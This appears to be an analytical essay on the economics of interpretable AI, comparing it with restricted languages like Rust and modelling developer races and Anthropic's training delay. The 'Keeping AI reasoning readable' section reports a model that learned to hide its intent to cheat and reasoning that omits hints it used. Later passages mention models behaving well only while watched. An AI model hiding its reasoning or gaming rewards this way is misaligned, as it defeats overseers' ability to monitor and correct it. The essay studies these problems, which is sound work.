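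There seems to be no reliable count of how many hospitals choose interpretable models over opaque ones. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65% used AI or other predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their record system. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had tested one for accuracy on their own patients. The many hospitals that skip this basic check are unlikely to pay much for a model they could fully understand.

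### Where investors put their money

Investors have put far more money into post hoc interpretability than into models that are interpretable by design. Guide Labs, the maker of Steerling-8B, raised about $9 million in 2024. Goodfire, which mainly develops tools for studying models after training, has raised about 23 times as much: $7 million in 2024, $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion.

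The comparison covers only two companies, and large developers don't publish what they spend on their own interpretability teams. Goodfire also wants to use its tools to guide training, so it may eventually help developers build more understandable models. Still, the difference makes commercial sense, because a post hoc company can sell its tools to people who already use the leading models, while Guide Labs has to persuade customers to switch to a less capable one.

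In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Julius Adebayo (2024), who runs Guide Labs, argues that this money is going to the wrong approach, post hoc interpretability, which he compares to reading tea leaves. In one test he cites, researchers scrambled the last layer of an image model, and 15 popular methods still produced plausible explanations. He also reports that suppressing certain concepts in Steerling-8B cut its harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than training on 10,000 labelled examples did. A customer might pay for that kind of control, but 29% is still a high rate, and the test shows only that the method beats one alternative on Guide Labs' own model.

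Anthropic has invested in companies that work on post hoc interpretability, including $1 million in Goodfire. Amodei hopes interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries where explanations are especially valuable. In 2025 he set a goal of having methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. These plans involve studying powerful models after training, and Amodei did not offer to sell a weaker model that people could understand better.

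### Favouring interpretable AI in government contracts

The US government could create demand as a buyer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 policy memo, proposes that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems, especially for national security and other high-stakes work. Agencies would count an opaque system's possible vulnerabilities as part of its cost:

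adjusted cost = price + expected loss from faults that nobody can find in advance.

If an opaque system costs $10 million with an expected loss of $4 million, and an interpretable one costs $12 million with an expected loss of $1 million, the agency would choose the second. An advantage over a strict mandate is that an opaque system could still win if it were much better or cheaper.

The loss is difficult to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, and that such a ranking is currently hard to define. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing standard measures, though this might be premature. Without them, a supplier could win a contract with explanations that look convincing but misrepresent how the model works.

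The memo also recommends research grants, tax credits and agreements to test AI systems jointly with companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly called for investment in interpretability research, but it did not direct agencies to prefer interpretable products. Amodei also thought it was too early to require companies by law to use interpretability, because it wasn't clear what exactly they should have to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

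### Keeping AI reasoning readable

Frontier developers have been more willing to discuss making sacrifices to keep reasoning readable. Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other AI systems can monitor that text for signs of deception or cheating. Developers could instead train models to reason in lists of numbers, as Meta researchers did in a small experiment in 2024. This might be more efficient, but nobody could simply read the reasoning.

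In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a paper that called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. The researchers made these recommendations as individuals and did not commit their employers to following them.

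OpenAI has described most clearly what developers give up for understandable AI. In March 2025 its researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. The researchers therefore advised developers not to train the reasoning text to look good, even though the text may then contain material unsuitable for customers. They called this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

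In December 2025 OpenAI reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor, but that running it takes more computation. Suppose for each answer the larger model uses 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents, and the smaller one uses 10,000 tokens at $3 per million, which costs 3 cents. The developer would then pay 50% more for the smaller model's answer. OpenAI has not promised to accept any particular cost increase, and no frontier developer seems to have published the most it would pay.

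Readable reasoning mainly helps with audits, because it doesn't make the underlying network understandable and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested how faithful this reasoning was by adding hints to questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint to choose its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time.

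## Does the software record predict demand for interpretable AI?

The argument that AI developers will accept interpretable models, as some software makers accepted restricted languages, depends on five premises.

1. The restriction buys a property that people can state and check.
2. Its cost is bounded and falls as tools improve.
3. Someone who bears the cost of failure can see whether a product has the property, and can insist on it.
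4. Restricted and unrestricted parts can work together, so adoption can be gradual.
5. No cheaper substitute is good enough.

Rust on Android came close to satisfying all five premises. A restriction can also spread when a premise is false, if customers or regulators push hard enough for it. MISRA C spread this way even though nobody had shown that it reduced faults. So interpretable AI could still spread if a premise is false, but voluntary demand for it would be less likely.

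### Can anyone check that a model is understandable?

Memory safety is easy to state, and Rust's compiler can check it without knowing what the program is for. Whether a model is understandable depends on who is examining it, how much time they have and what they want to know.

Researchers have proposed definitions, but the results vary greatly with the definition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who tested whether individual weights have short descriptions, treat a weight of zero as trivially interpretable because it does nothing. Suppose that 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and that 15% of the nonzero weights have a reliable description. The interpretable share is 15% if zeros don't count. If they do, it is

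0.999 + 0.001 × 0.15 = 99.915%.

A buyer can't tell from either figure whether anyone can predict what the model will do. A single weight can also be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes sceptics who think the problem has no solution. They expect faithful explanations to become more complex as models do, until the explanations are useless. Potts, who works on interpretability, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without despairing. This is a good reason to continue the research, but a buyer may want a guarantee of how a model will behave, which biologists don't have to give for organisms.

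Buyers can ask for something narrower than understanding. A lender could require that no concept related to sex contribute more than a set amount to a decision. Steerling-8B's final step makes it possible to calculate that contribution, although information about sex could still leak into concepts with other names. Rust also spread before people had agreed on a general definition of memory safety, because its compiler's rules served as a working definition.

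The hazards of a general-purpose model also depend on where customers use it. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a safety-critical system into eight steps. The first five describe the system's surroundings, requirements and hazards, and check that the safety requirements deal with those hazards. The developer of a general-purpose model can therefore hardly do these five steps. Memory safety avoids this problem because it means the same thing in a game as in a braking system. Even if people could read a language model completely, each customer would still have to decide what to look for.

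### Will the penalty stay small?

The drawbacks of restricted languages often shrank over time. Ada's compilers caught up with their rivals, and SPARK's tools added support for pointers. Estimates of the overhead of interpretable AI range from at most 15% more running time for tensor networks to at least 100 times as much computation for weight-sparse models.

The penalty could also grow as models become more capable. *safety tax functions*, a LessWrong post, suggests treating the resources needed for safety as a function of capability. Developers who find a lasting solution can stop spending extra on safety at some level of capability, while others might have to devote a constant share of their resources to it forever.

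Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a formula that also allows the burden to rise. A developer divides its computing power between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. The results are

performance p = B × Xₚ^β

safety s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure the developer's efficiency, while α and β measure how much extra computing power helps. A positive θ means that safety gets harder to achieve as performance improves. If the developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, safety changes by a factor of

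c^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5 and the budget grows 100-fold, safety improves about 3.2 times when θ is 0.5. When θ is 1.5, safety falls to about a third of its earlier level, even though the developer still spends the same share of the budget on it. Guide Labs claims that its penalty doesn't grow with scale, which would mean θ is low for its design, but the evidence comes mostly from small models.

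Restricted languages kept the growth of checking work under control by letting tools check a program in pieces. SPARK's prover checks each procedure separately, and Rust's compiler works in much the same way, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the program's length. Training doesn't normally divide a neural network into pieces that people can check separately. An interpretable architecture probably needs such pieces to keep the work of checking it manageable.

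Cheaper computing alone won't solve this, because it lowers the price of restricted and unrestricted models in the same proportion. A restricted model that costs ten times as much as an unrestricted one will still cost ten times as much.

### Who can insist on it?

AI customers are in a weaker position than aviation regulators, who can keep an unsafe aircraft out of service, or Google, which pays to fix flaws in Android. Someone who buys Steerling-8B can't tell from Guide Labs' published figures how much the named concepts contribute. The worst failures of a general-purpose model may also harm people who never bought it.

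Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that employees can influence companies in some ways that customers can't. He asks people who choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

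The mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and understand a developer's methods better than most customers do. But Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in presenting his company as a good influence. The mechanism would help here only if recruits cared about interpretable architectures in particular.

Outside evaluators could also fill the gap. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants a law that requires every frontier company to admit them. They could see how well a company understands its models, but unlike customers, they couldn't refuse to buy one. Amodei also proposes letting the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Together, the two measures would let evaluators check how well models are understood and let the government insist on that understanding. Because this demand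 would come from law, it would be closer to the history of aviation than to that of Rust.

In some markets, customer demand may be enough. Jensen and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe. But buyers would probably judge safety by the car's accident record, which can be good even if the model is opaque.

### Can developers adopt it gradually?

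Google could add Rust to Android piece by piece because Rust and C++ code can communicate through defined interfaces. A neural network usually has no such interfaces inside it. The bridges that Gao and colleagues built between sparse and ordinary models suit gradual adoption because they can start from an existing ordinary model, but they leave that model as hard to read as before.

Developers could instead draw the boundary between whole models. They would keep an ordinary model for most tasks and send the dangerous ones to an interpretable model. Suppose that the restricted model costs k times as much per task and handles a fraction f of the tasks. If the ordinary model would cost 1 in total, the combined cost is

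(1 − f) × 1 + f × k = 1 + f(k − 1).

| Share of tasks, f | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.009 | 1.099 | 1.999 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.99 | 10.99 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10.9 | 100.9 |

A tenfold penalty on 1% of tasks therefore adds only 9% to the total, and a hundredfold penalty almost doubles it. The best argument that an expensive architecture could find buyers is that they could use it for only a small share of tasks. Companies already work this way with people, giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send requests to those employees.

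The calculation assumes that the company can recognise risky tasks beforehand. Suppose that 1% of tasks are risky, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The restricted model then handles

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85%

of the tasks. At k = 100 the total cost is about 6.8 instead of 1.99, and one risky task in ten still goes to the opaque model. As with static analysis, false alarms account for most of the expense.

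A company can avoid some of this by sorting tasks by what they allow the model to do. It can't easily tell from a request whether the answer will cause harm, but it can easily tell whether the task needs permission to transfer money or change a power station's settings. Rust similarly allows dangerous operations only in marked blocks. Sorting by permission works less well for harmful advice, which requires no special access.

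The formula also covers only the cost of running the models, and assumes that the restricted model can do the risky tasks as well as the ordinary one. Sending it fewer tasks doesn't make it cheaper to train. If training makes up half of an ordinary model's total cost, and the restricted model costs k times as much to train as well as to run, the combined cost of both models is

0.5 × (1 + k) + 0.5 × (1 + f(k − 1)).

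If f is 1%, this is about 6 for k = 10 and 51 for k = 100. A developer could train a smaller restricted model, but the most dangerous tasks may require the most capable model. The calculation therefore favours restricted models that are cheap to train or shared by many companies.

### Are there cheaper substitutes?

C programmers have many tools for testing and analysing code, but these have not eliminated memory-safety flaws. Google could use its records of memory-safety exploits to estimate what a cheaper measure than Rust would miss. Bounds checks address only 40% of those exploits, which helped to justify the additional cost of Rust.

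AI developers have substitutes too, including behavioural tests, post hoc interpretability and guards. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely first on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. His example is the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Behavioural testing revealed the problem, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit inside the model. Potts wrote in 2025 that he still had no example of interpretability meaningfully helping to make AI safer.

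Bloomfield and Rushby have less confidence in tests. They criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on weak evidence, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and on further adjustments to the same model. But they favour a separate guard as the remedy. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by watching a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, without modelling its core in detail. This suggests less demand for interpretable models wherever safe behaviour is this easy to define, though such a rule is much harder to write for medical or legal advice.

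Tests and guards are likely to be weakest against a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Potts also expects behavioural tests to break down eventually as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, so he would invest in interpretability. Even then, customers may prefer post hoc tools that work on the best available model.

The comparison with C is incomplete because nobody has a similar measure of what post hoc tools miss. A successful attack reveals a flaw in a C program, whereas a deceptive model may give no sign until it does harm. Researchers could plant hidden behaviours in ordinary and interpretable models and see which ones people find, as AdaCore did with faults in Tokeneer. Most customers now have no evidence that the cheaper post hoc tools are inadequate, but they would have a reason to pay for interpretable models if people consistently found far more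 of the planted behaviours in them.

### Paying the alignment tax and reducing it

A restriction can be worthwhile for the whole industry and still lose money for the first company that adopts it. Christiano's distinction between paying the alignment tax and reducing it therefore matters. Someone can persuade one developer to pay the tax, or help a group of developers pay it together. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses reducing the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by transforming existing algorithms so that they become aligned.

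Some understandable models, such as weight-sparse transformers and Steerling-8B, start from a different design, while Draye and colleagues restricted a model that others had already trained. The encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* says that progress on alignable algorithms has to be "differential", or faster than progress on other algorithms. If both improve equally, the penalty stays the same.

A developer that accepts the interpretability tax becomes less competitive unless its rivals accept it too, so it needs a large lead or an agreement with them. A published method that reduces the tax helps every developer and requires no agreement. The US Defense Department relied on making others pay for Ada, and by 1997 it planned to cut almost all its funding for tools that could have reduced the cost.

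### How rivalry affects safety spending

Jensen and colleagues use their formulas to model a contest between developers. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and its chance of causing no disaster is s/(1 + s). If any developer causes a disaster, the winner gets no prize.

Here is an invented example with two developers. Each has a performance of 10 and a safety score of 9, so each has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. An interpretable architecture would lower a developer's performance to 8 but raise its safety score to 19, which means a 95% chance. If only one developer adopts it, that developer can expect

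8/18 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.38

of the prize. The table leaves out the cost of computing power.

| Who adopts the restriction | Developer A's expected share of the prize | Developer B's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Only A | 0.380 | 0.475 |
| Both | 0.451 | 0.451 |

Developers A and B both do better if both adopt the restriction than if neither does, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Much of the benefit of A's safer model goes to B, which gives up no performance for it. However, if the restriction lowered performance by less than 10%, each developer would gain by adopting it alone.

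Liability would also change the outcome. In the model, each developer suffers a loss if there is a disaster. If that loss were more than about 56% of the value of the prize, each developer in the example would adopt the restriction whatever its rival did. Developers who expect outsiders to bear most of the harm will count a much smaller loss.

Jensen's summary of the model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, reports that safety tends to be higher when one developer is far ahead. Safety can be especially poor when the leader has only a small advantage, because the others may neglect safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people in a simplified race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they reacted to what their opponent had just done. The participants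 weren't running AI companies, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in practice.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models speed. A company slows down by another month only if the delay reduces the total hazard by more than a certain amount. For an industry that acts together, this threshold is the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25%. For one of N competing companies, it is

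N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the companies have at stake. With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%, or 33 times as high. In the model, the companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

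Gan's result for better safety research suggests that competition could cancel some of the safety gained from interpretable models. In Gan's assumed scenario, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changes speed. But competing companies respond by going faster, so the probability falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. Gan doesn't present these numbers as estimates of the real danger. The mechanism is still plausible, because a company that understands its models better may feel able to develop them faster.

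Competition doesn't always prevent restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose profits both end if there is a disaster. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate m. If they keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g × m, but there is no risk. Both firms are better off keeping pace if the effective hazard of racing is above

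(1 − g) × m.

If g is 0.5 and profits grow by 20% a year when both race, that threshold is 10% a year. Each firm may still be tempted to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard is high enough. In between, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress, because one can build a lead before the other responds. An interpretable architecture wouldn't solve that problem, since a company can keep an understandable model secret.

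### How far behind would a restricted model be?

The price of a given level of AI performance falls so fast that a cost penalty can also be described as a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. A restricted model that costs k times as much reaches today's price for ordinary models after t years, where

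13^t = k, so t = ln k / ln 13.

A 10-fold penalty therefore means a lag of about 11 months, and a 100-fold penalty means about 21.5 months. A 15% penalty, the worst case for tensor networks, means about 20 days.

The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and more slowly two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a separate study that found very different rates for two mathematics tests.

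| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Lag for a 10-fold penalty | Lag for a 100-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (a newly reached score) | 6 months | 13 months |
| 24.5-fold (MATH 500) | 9 months | 17 months |
| 13-fold (average) | 11 months | 21.5 months |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 18 months | 36 months |
| 3.2-fold (AIME 2024) | 24 months | 47 months |

The calculation assumes that the restricted model gets cheaper at the same rate as ordinary models. That may not happen, because many savings come from chips and software designed for ordinary models. It also assumes that benchmark scores measure what customers want, and that somebody can afford to train the restricted model. The lag is in price, so a customer willing to pay k times as much doesn't have to wait.

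A lag of 11 months would be long for a leading developer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that accepted a 10-fold penalty on all its products could lose its whole lead. At the average rate, a penalty of about 1.9-fold would erase a three-month lead.

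### Anthropic's training delay

The software record suggests that a company in close competition will accept a small disadvantage voluntarily, but will want its rivals to be bound to do the same before it accepts a large one. Anthropic provided a partial test on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

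*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. No customer or law required this, so it counts against the view that competition prevents developers from giving up anything for safety.

How much Anthropic gave up is less clear. If the whole six weeks became a lasting lag, it would equal a price penalty of about 34% by the formula above. But Anthropic didn't stop its other research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days in the group's model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A lag of 2 to 3 days would equal a penalty of about 2%.

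Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially because Amodei announced several things at once.

Anthropic's waiting period is a clearer test. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

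| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and they assume that the rule lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. They explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's because both use the AI Futures Project's model.

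Anthropic thus accepted the short wait on its own but asked for a law before accepting the long one. This fits the prediction, as does *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

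Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter counted the transfer of researchers among several sacrifices Anthropic had made besides the delay.

The delay is also only indirect evidence about interpretable models. Anthropic accepted it to do security and alignment work on a model of its usual kind, and the late start won't make the finished model any worse for customers. A restricted architecture, however, could make every answer slower, more expensive or less accurate for as long as the company sold the model.

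### Cheap open-weight rivals

Developers of interpretable models also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI reported in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A 10-fold penalty would set a restricted frontier model back about 11 months, so a customer would need a strong reason to pay for one when a free model at home might perform about as well.

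Alex Tabarrok thinks people overestimate the threat from open models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that frontier models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This may protect the leading companies, but it makes things harder for the maker of an interpretable model, who has to compete with both cheap open models and frontier models that are getting cheaper.

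Gan's model suggests that openness could slow the race under ideal conditions. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, so each would have as much reason to slow down as the whole industry does. In practice, releases come late, and companies keep some findings private. Open-weight models also don't necessarily reveal how their makers trained them.

Open models may be more useful as a starting point for restricted ones. A small company could restrict an open model after its normal training, as Draye and colleagues did with attention, and avoid most of the training cost. Sending only risky tasks to a restricted model doesn't reduce that cost. The company could then sell the restricted model for a narrow use in which a regulator or insurer wanted to see how it worked. It would still have to show that the restriction made the model's decisions easier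 to check in that use.
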